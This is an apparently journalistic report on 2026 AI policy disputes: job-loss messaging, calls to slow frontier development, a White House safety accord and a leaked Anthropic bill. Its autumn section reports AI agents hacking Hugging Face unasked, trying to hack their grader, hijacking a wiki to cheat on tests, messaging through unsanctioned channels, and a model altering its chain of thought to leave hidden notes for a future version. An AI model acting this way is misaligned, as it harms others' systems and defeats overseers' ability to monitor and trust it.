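Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also warned in January 2026 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and destabilize economies and society, The Straits Times reported. In February, Suleyman said that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months.

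OpenAI was also preparing for large job losses. It published 13 pages of policy proposals on April 6, the day before Anthropic announced Mythos. They included taxes on robots, a four-day week and a public wealth fund that would pay cash to people who had lost income because of AI.

That same spring, Altman said that the purpose of AI was not to take people's jobs, and called AI executives "tone-deaf" for saying that it would. Huang had always predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, but he now harshly criticized chief executives who described their technology as a job killer. Andreessen also attacked forecasts that AI would destroy jobs.

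Altman's message changed less than it seemed to. Noahpinion traces his early views to a 2014 warning of "a new idle class" and a 2021 prediction that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. But by 2024 he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and he said much the same in 2025. The main changes in 2026 were his emphasis and his willingness to criticize rivals who predicted the opposite. His new message still fits badly with OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

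The optimists argue that new technologies have usually created new kinds of work, and that cheaper work increases demand. Suppose AI lets one programmer do the work of two. If customers then order three times as much software, employers need 50% more programmers. If orders grow by only half, they need 25% fewer. Amodei's forecast could come true even if orders tripled, provided AI became able to do the additional work as well.

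### Why the message about jobs changed

New evidence could explain a more cheerful message about jobs. In a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, published in March 2026, 90% of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment in the previous three years. Oxford Economics, an advisory firm, found that hiring in the information sector had risen alongside layoffs. The layoffs were also unreliable evidence of AI's effect on jobs, since Altman himself complained that some companies were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

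These figures show that mass job losses had not begun, but they cannot refute a forecast that runs until January 2031. They also do little to explain Altman's timing, because he had been optimistic about work since 2024 and OpenAI published its plans for widespread disruption after the survey and the briefing came out.

AI's falling popularity fits the timing better. Polls had turned strongly against AI, and some politicians and executives were openly discussing whether the government should nationalize the leading laboratories. Noahpinion argues that a company can negotiate better terms with a government that does not see it as a destroyer of jobs. But Anthropic faced the same public, and Amodei was still the most vocal in predicting that AI would replace people. Unpopularity gave every developer a reason to soften its message, so it cannot by itself explain why only some did.

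Rivalry might explain the difference. Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue and market valuation, and OpenAI could benefit from presenting itself as the company that helps workers while Anthropic replaces them. This would appeal to voters and to people who choose their own chatbot. It's less clear that it would win business contracts, because employers who want to cut costs may like the idea of replacing staff. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Penn told Nolan that the model could replace knowledge work in some cases and also expand what people used AI for. Replacing knowledge work is a selling point to employers, but office workers could find it as threatening as Amodei's forecast.

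## Autumn 2026: Leading developers call for a slowdown and others reject it

Anthropic's April warning about Mythos was mainly about what hackers could do with such a model, but in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no hacker directing them. Amodei later said the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their work. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

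By the end of September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the whole industry to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive considered such warnings irresponsible, and the US president had called talk of AI endangering humanity a hoax.

### How the companies described the incidents

OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Financial Express. However, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

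Reuters revealed another case in early September. OpenAI's agents had taken over a communally edited German website earlier in the year and used it as a base for cheating on tests, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it needed to be more transparent, and disclosed that agents had sent each other messages through unsanctioned message boards and uploaded files to the internet. Microsoft's Suleyman described a further incident, in which OpenAI found evidence that a model had altered its *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes while solving a problem, to leave messages for a future version of itself. Developers read these notes to see what a model is doing, so tampering makes the model harder to monitor.

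Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* cites a Reuters report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents hacking into other companies' systems. Amodei called the incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic, similar but "less severe", and wrote that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. OpenAI had made the break-in sound exceptional by calling it "unprecedented", while Amodei presented it as a problem for the whole industry. That meant admitting faults at Anthropic, but it also supported his case for rules that would bind its rivals.

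### The employees' letter

Also in July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people signed. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

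The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The concern therefore extended beyond Anthropic, though signatories' personal comments did not represent their employers.

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in one of these comments that nobody was willing to stop alone. If each company would prefer to slow down once it knew the others had, companies mainly need a reliable way to check on one another. They also need someone to punish cheating if a company would prefer to pull ahead instead. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others do. That could be enough to start an agreement among willing companies,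 but it would not restrain an unwilling one.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first main stage of building a model. On September 8 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was marketing and said that many executives chose moderate words for the press but admitted their fear in private.

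Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Altman had used much the same reasoning to propose OpenAI in 2015.

He did not consider existing models an extinction risk. He told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into systems and damage infrastructure. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

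Outsiders cannot check what executives told Coxon in private, but one of his former colleagues confirmed part of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that the risk from present models was low but that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an admission that a company seeking only to advertise its competence would be unlikely to make.

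### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay four days later, on September 12. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was the Hugging Face break-in, because a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. The other was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. He thought this had drastically accelerated progress since about the summer.

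By "pacing" he did not mean stopping. Companies would continue to train models, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
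- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect models against theft. He also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards immediately, because laws take time.

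Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because companies would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for misalignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believed that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for this research.

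This is a better argument for slowing down now than in 2023, but it depends on research producing results in the extra time. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence makes that time look more necessary, but also less certain to be enough. In September, Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, which lets outsiders observe the pace of development but doesn't change it.

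### Where the other companies stood

The replies below come mainly from Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* and Financial Express. The last column, from Hindustan Times, is about a voluntary safety accord that President Trump presented on September 29.

| Company | Position | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman: "we need to pace the frontier"; promised evaluators the same access | Brockman signed |
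| Google | Hassabis: the essay points "towards the right path forward", with details to work out | Pichai signed |
| xAI | Musk: "Dario is right" | Musk signed |
| Microsoft | Suleyman: the warnings are "responsible", and regulation is not a "dangerous word" | Nadella attended but did not sign |
| Amazon | "We don’t see it as a choice between progress and safety" | Founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign |
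| Meta | Zuckerberg: the accord is a starting point for industry-wide standards | Zuckerberg signed |
| Nvidia | Huang distanced himself from a coordinated slowdown | Huang signed |

Only Altman's reply included a specific promise. Hassabis connected the essay with Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry standards body, and Musk replied with three words that included no commitment. Suleyman defended the debate and the case for regulation without promising to build models more slowly. He argued that governments, companies and consumer groups had worked out standards for everything people now trust, and that AI was going through the same process. Amazon opposed the idea that safety requires delay. It wanted companies to test models rigorously and release them only when they were safe.

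### The case against slowing down

Huang objected first to the prediction itself. His "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030 and Hubinger's figure cover different periods. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4% would come by the end of 2030, and the two men would clearly disagree. If nearly all of it came later, they would almost agree about 2030, but Huang's answer would not cover the years that worry Hubinger most.

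His second objection was legal. He suspected that some companies calling for a slowdown were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" rather than asking for more laws. A company could benefit from a new safety law that protected anyone who complied with it from lawsuits. Amodei rejected such protection in November, in passages quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that AI companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every AI regulation. He also wanted regulation, and disagreed with people who think liability alone can ensure safety.

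Trump objected on different grounds. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that he dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". His adviser David Sacks attributed the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But China's Foreign Ministry also criticized people for "fomenting various threats" about AI, which suggests that the Chinese government did not welcome the warnings.

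Competition with China is still a serious reason for caution about a slowdown, because one that binds only American developers would reduce their lead. Amodei accepted this, but he estimated that American laboratories were sometimes six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and thought the country could spare some of that time for safety. He and the administration therefore disagreed both about how large the danger was and about how much of the lead to give up to reduce it.

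Some members of Congress considered Amodei's plan too weak. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI and introduce criminal penalties for companies whose AI breaks the law. Representative Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra withdrawn from public use unless the company could guarantee that it was safe.

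In Europe, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported pacing AI development and cited the companies' own warnings. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too", she said. Germany's digital ministry did not consider halting development a viable option. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, was wary of definitive statements about AI's dangers, which he said can become a way to escape collective responsibility.

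### The White House accord

The accord fits on one page. As IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it, each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
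- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but nobody can enforce it. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but they wrote that it might make sense to turn the promises into law over time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Basu reports that Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership.

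None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which helps explain how Amodei and Huang could sign the same document. Huang could support audits without supporting a slowdown, and he said at the White House that safety is how companies earn trust. On the same day, Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Researchers use that name for the systems they fear most, but the order also applies it to ordinary AI products.

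### Amodei's proposals for a law

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He proposed a law that would apply only to the leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei asks for laws to slow frontier AI") summarizes its five principles:

- *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess a new model when they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
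- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Every leading developer would have to admit them.
- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next ones, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
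- *Pacing.* An agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power but proposed no specific thresholds.

The waiting period would delay research by less than its full length, because a company could continue working with its older model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, then

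research time lost = waiting period × (1 − 1/*s*)

If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay a company's research by 30 days and a 90-day wait by 45. If the model sped up research by only 10%, the 60-day wait would delay it by about five and a half days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was accelerating research most, as intended. It would also give companies a reason to argue that a new model was not "much more capable" than the last one.

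Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum, so that most state rules could be stricter. But a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argued that Anthropic was lobbying for minimal oversight, despite what Amodei wrote in his essays.

Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why he expected to notice a problem in time, or whether he would want a pause that included every country. Thezvi also doubted that the law could stop companies from writing risk assessments that met its requirements but revealed little. Common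 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better.

### What the companies did

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and conceded that it was small in a race where American laboratories are often a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. He called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

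Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capabilities research. By the formula above, that would delay its research by only seven days even if the model doubled the speed of research. Amodei admitted that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to wait longer only if its rivals must wait too, but such a short voluntary period is weak evidence that Anthropic would welcome the full 90 days.

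Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their best models during the autumn, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month as Amodei's second essay. This was consistent with his definition of pacing, which allows releases. A better test of pacing is whether models are improving more slowly than they otherwise would have, and it is too early to tell from a delay that runs until January.

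OpenAI probably gave up more by pausing the training of its most capable models than by putting off its stock listing. Altman said the company would stay private until it could "make confident safety decisions", which would spare it some pressure from shareholders. OpenAI also had another way to raise money, as it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu reports that on September 29, the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

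Opponents of a slowdown acted more cautiously than their language suggested. Huang signed a promise of outside audits. Under Trump, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, already tested some companies' models. The White House also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei praised.

By early December, Congress had not passed the kind of law Amodei wanted or the ban Casar and Sanders sought. Both would have to wait until at least January 2027 for a Congress under Democratic control. The government had restricted remote access to advanced chips, which led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI. The first new binding rules therefore applied to the sale of computing power, and developers still decided for themselves how fast to improve their models.

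## Are the warnings a sales pitch? The dispute from 2021 to October 2026

In April Altman accused Anthropic of marketing fear, and President Trump later called the autumn's warnings a hoax. The suspicion behind both remarks is older. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay on what he called *criti-hype*, meaning criticism in which the writer accepts a seller's claim that a technology will transform the world but argues that the result will be terrible.

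In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the term with a complaint by the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow thinks Mark Zuckerberg impresses investors by exaggerating how well Meta's technology can make people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" therefore helps the company advertise its technology.

Vinsel also borrowed the historian David C. Brock's phrase *wishful worries* for problems that people would be lucky to have, compared with the ones they already have. Anyone who worries about how people will fill their days once machines do all the work assumes that the machines will be able to do it.

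Vinsel was criticizing academics and journalists, who mostly had nothing to sell. The idea changed when people applied it to AI companies, where the critic could also be the seller. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode prompted by Vinsel's essay, described predictions of ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something". In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that people who promise a machine paradise and people who predict extinction both make the mistake of treating AI as immensely powerful and its arrival as inevitable, and that both overlook the harm companies are doing with it now.

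A warning is criti-hype only if the seller's claim is exaggerated. People who repeated Anthropic's claim that Mythos could carry out long cyberattacks were passing on something the British government had tested, while Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived had much less support. Doubts about what AI can do have therefore held up poorly on hacking but better on AGI.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) separates three accusations that critics often combine: that the warnings sell the product, that they distract from present harms, and that they win favorable rules. Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, considers all three clearly false. They need separate answers because a warning that drives customers away could still lead to a law that favors the company.

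### Do warnings sell the product?

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings work as advertising whether or not the speaker intends it. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he accepts that the risks may be real. But he argues that people who invest in the most valuable companies in history have to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilization. Such a technology would also seem capable of routine work like answering emails. Jacob Coxon's insistence that his resignation was not a marketing stunt therefore doesn't rebut Serazio's argument.

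Research on persuasion supports part of this. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments and found that advertisements that mentioned a drawback without answering it seemed more credible but were no more persuasive than those that left it out. Messages that raised an objection and then answered it were more persuasive than messages that ignored it.

If the experimental results carry over to AI, the warnings that help sell a product are the ones that come with a remedy. Anthropic's warning about viruses when it released Claude Opus 4 fits this description, because the company also strengthened its safeguards. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence came without a remedy. The experiments also dealt with ordinary drawbacks, so their results may not apply to a product that could kill the customer.

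Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In the ones he describes, AI organizes a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If fear sold AI to households, some of these advertisers would presumably have tried it. Serazio's argument is more plausible when applied to investors.

Warnings about AI can also hurt the company that issues them. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Whatever prompted these decisions, a company that has called its own models dangerous will find it hard to object when officials restrict them.

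According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, developers use rogue agents as "equal parts marketing tool and call to regulatory action". The same article mentions that Anthropic had just disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking an outside system. It is hard to see how that disclosure helps to sell Claude to a bank. The bank's security staff would value a model that finds a flaw nobody noticed for 27 years, but one that breaks into strangers' computers without being asked is a legal risk.

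So the accusation fits warnings about what a model can do for its user much better than warnings about what it might do on its own. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue while giving the more alarming warnings, but its customers may just have preferred its products. A better test would compare how orders changed after a warning among customers who heard it and similar customers who did not.

### Do they distract from present harms?

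*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies draw attention away from documented harms by talking about enormous future ones. Kayser-Bril, who works for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, points out that even the nuclear industry never tried this and always played down the danger of an accident. He also sees it as a different method from the one US cigarette companies used. In December 1953 the heads of several of those companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research that threatened their business. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their standard reply.

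Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the one-sentence extinction statement that company leaders had signed in May, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than planning this at a secret meeting.

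The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI was already lobbying against parts of the AI Act in 2022, before the extinction statement. The final law still covered high-risk uses and added duties for the most powerful models. If talk of catastrophe influenced the law, it may have increased the burden on the largest developers.

Kayser-Bril has a stronger case with Elon Musk, who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded his own AI company that year. Kayser-Bril compares this with Musk's 2013 proposal for a "hyperloop", a transport system that existed only in theory. He says the proposal was meant to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California.

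Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into steps. It starts from four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

- Investment and hype increase.
- Technology executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion toward the future.
- Politicians write laws about future systems.

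The argument then needs a further premise, that these effects leave less attention for present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of this. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by minimizing risks. They also noted that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes, but signed several bills on deepfakes. They conceded that some distraction is possible. For example, money spent on cleaning up training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent extinction.

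One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Some of the paper's evidence is also weak. Swoboda and colleagues cite findings that internet searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and that ethics organizations kept their funding. But ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything about AI, so interest in present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

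An experiment can deal with that problem by showing different messages to similar people at the same time. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three such experiments in the journal PNAS, with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to pick convenient results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, then said how much various dangers worried them.

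The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers forget about discrimination when they hear about extinction, but it doesn't show how the warnings affect legislators and newsrooms. A person answering a survey can worry about both dangers, while committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Reading a few headlines also differs from following years of coverage. To test Kayser-Bril's claim, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and articles about each kind of danger before and after May 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

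Companies' formal documents do not follow the pattern he describes. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, far more of the listed developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination than the risk of misalignment.

Vinsel later made a similar complaint about the critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 essay in which he accused progressive academics of publicly denouncing technology's harms while choosing to study fashionable inventions that few people used yet. The charge is weaker against those who study chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people were using by 2025.

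### Do they win favorable rules?

In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. In September 2026 Huang said of the leaders who were predicting doom, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons", which became the headline of Hong (2026). Huang suspected that some of them wanted relief from existing law. According to Tom's Hardware, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that a developer unable to contain its experiments could face civil and even criminal liability, and he called the developers' campaign a "distraction".

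Nvidia has an interest here besides chip sales. It now owns Hugging Face, so it would gain from a strict rule that developers must pay for break-ins like the one in July.

Sacks and Huang attributed different plans to Anthropic. If Sacks was right, the company should want demanding rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't, whereas if Huang was right, it should want rules that protect it from lawsuits.

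On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is a better test of these accusations than an essay or a speech, because Anthropic wrote it for lawmakers and did not expect the public to read it. It was also an opening offer in a negotiation, so it may not show what Anthropic most wants.

### The leaked bill

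The draft would have required leading developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security program. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

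Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July, and with the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) had published in June. The table's middle column relies mainly on *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The last column summarizes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, which thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

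| | June framework | October draft | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for evaluators | Explore licensing; perhaps assign evaluators at random | No licenses; evaluators certify themselves | Will propose requirements and ways to stop companies shopping for lenient evaluators |
| Blocking a model | Several options, from direct agency orders to lawsuits | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal judge | Courts need a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody uses the power |
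| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state laws on frontier AI; stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Will revise the wording to leave states a larger role |
| Liability | Obeying federal rules gives no immunity | Keeps state common law on liability, according to Cimino | The damage threshold does not absolve companies |
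| Updating the rules | An agency reviews who is covered and may help keep guidance current | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Is studying how government could adjust the pace of development |

**Licenses.** Under the draft, developers could have paid their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition stops a company from paying for a particular verdict, but the company can still decline to rehire an evaluator that finds too many problems. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic's June framework had already warned about "evaluator shopping" and suggested remedies that the draft left out.

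Commerce would have had to make its own detailed case to the judge, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have had to consider how much a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

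The word "imminent" may have mattered even more. In September, Amodei warned about a swarm of agents at least six months in the future. A judge might well decide that a danger so far away is not imminent, in which case the government could not have used the draft law to act on it.

Anthropic's draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to Hashim. Anthropic lists all three among the laws it has advocated. The FRONTIER Act would override them too, but Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The eight states suing OpenAI were asking a court to use that kind of power by stopping the company from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

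Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, made the most damaging comparison. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi, quotes him as saying that the draft was weaker than the June framework and so, by Anthropic's own standard, should not have overridden any state law. The draft's ban on new standards from Commerce was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, when it endorsed SB 53, that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances.

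The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim acknowledged that it had good provisions on company security, and Bullock thought it gave evaluators better access to information. Cimino added that a court could halt a model's use inside the company, and that developers would have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. By that account, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, though the damage was far too small to justify blocking the model.

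### What the bill says about the two accusations

Cimino answered the critics on October 18. He said that the draft translated the June proposals into legislative language, that Anthropic had shared it with only a few congressional offices, and that it did not include everything the company wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", but said it was there because some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law that left the states free to regulate. This is a serious defense, since a strong bill has no effect if it cannot pass. Thezvi replied that the politics had already moved toward safety and that Congress was about to change hands, which made October a strange time to offer such a compromise.

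The draft gives Sacks little support. It did not require developers to obtain licenses, and its enforcement was too weak to keep anyone out of the market. He still objected that its threshold for frontier models was low enough to catch much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) ("Anthropic will rewrite part of its AI bill after criticism from specialists"), from the Russian outlet iXBT. The June framework would have covered only developers that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and few start-ups come close to either figure.

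Huang was wrong about compensation but partly right about the courts. The June framework would not have protected a developer from paying for the harm it caused, and according to Cimino, neither would the draft. But a court can also order a company to stop, and Calvin thought the draft would probably make such orders harder to obtain than under existing law. That change could be worth more than protection from damages to a developer whose next model is worth billions of dollars.

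Profit is only one possible reason for this. Bullock pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a president could abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic had just been through a ban and a forced suspension, and the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the company was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at any moment. This explains the demanding standard for Commerce fairly well, but not why Anthropic wanted to take the same power away from the states, which had not used it against the company.

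Critics can accuse a company of regulatory capture over almost any bill it supports, because strict rules keep out competitors and weak rules leave the company alone. A fairer test is to compare the company's proposals with its own earlier promises and with what its rivals offer. Anthropic's draft fell short of the June framework. Bullock criticized it sharply, but he also called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had proposed.

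### Scott Alexander's defense

Alexander published his defense on October 15, the day before the leak. He argued that independent experts are as worried as the companies, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

As evidence of expert opinion, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher. About 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning and now campaign about the dangers of AI. Alexander notes that LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company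 worth $3 billion.

Some people have also risked or given up money over their concerns about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. These costly signals are strong evidence that the people who left meant what they said, but weaker evidence about the sincerity of the executives who stayed.

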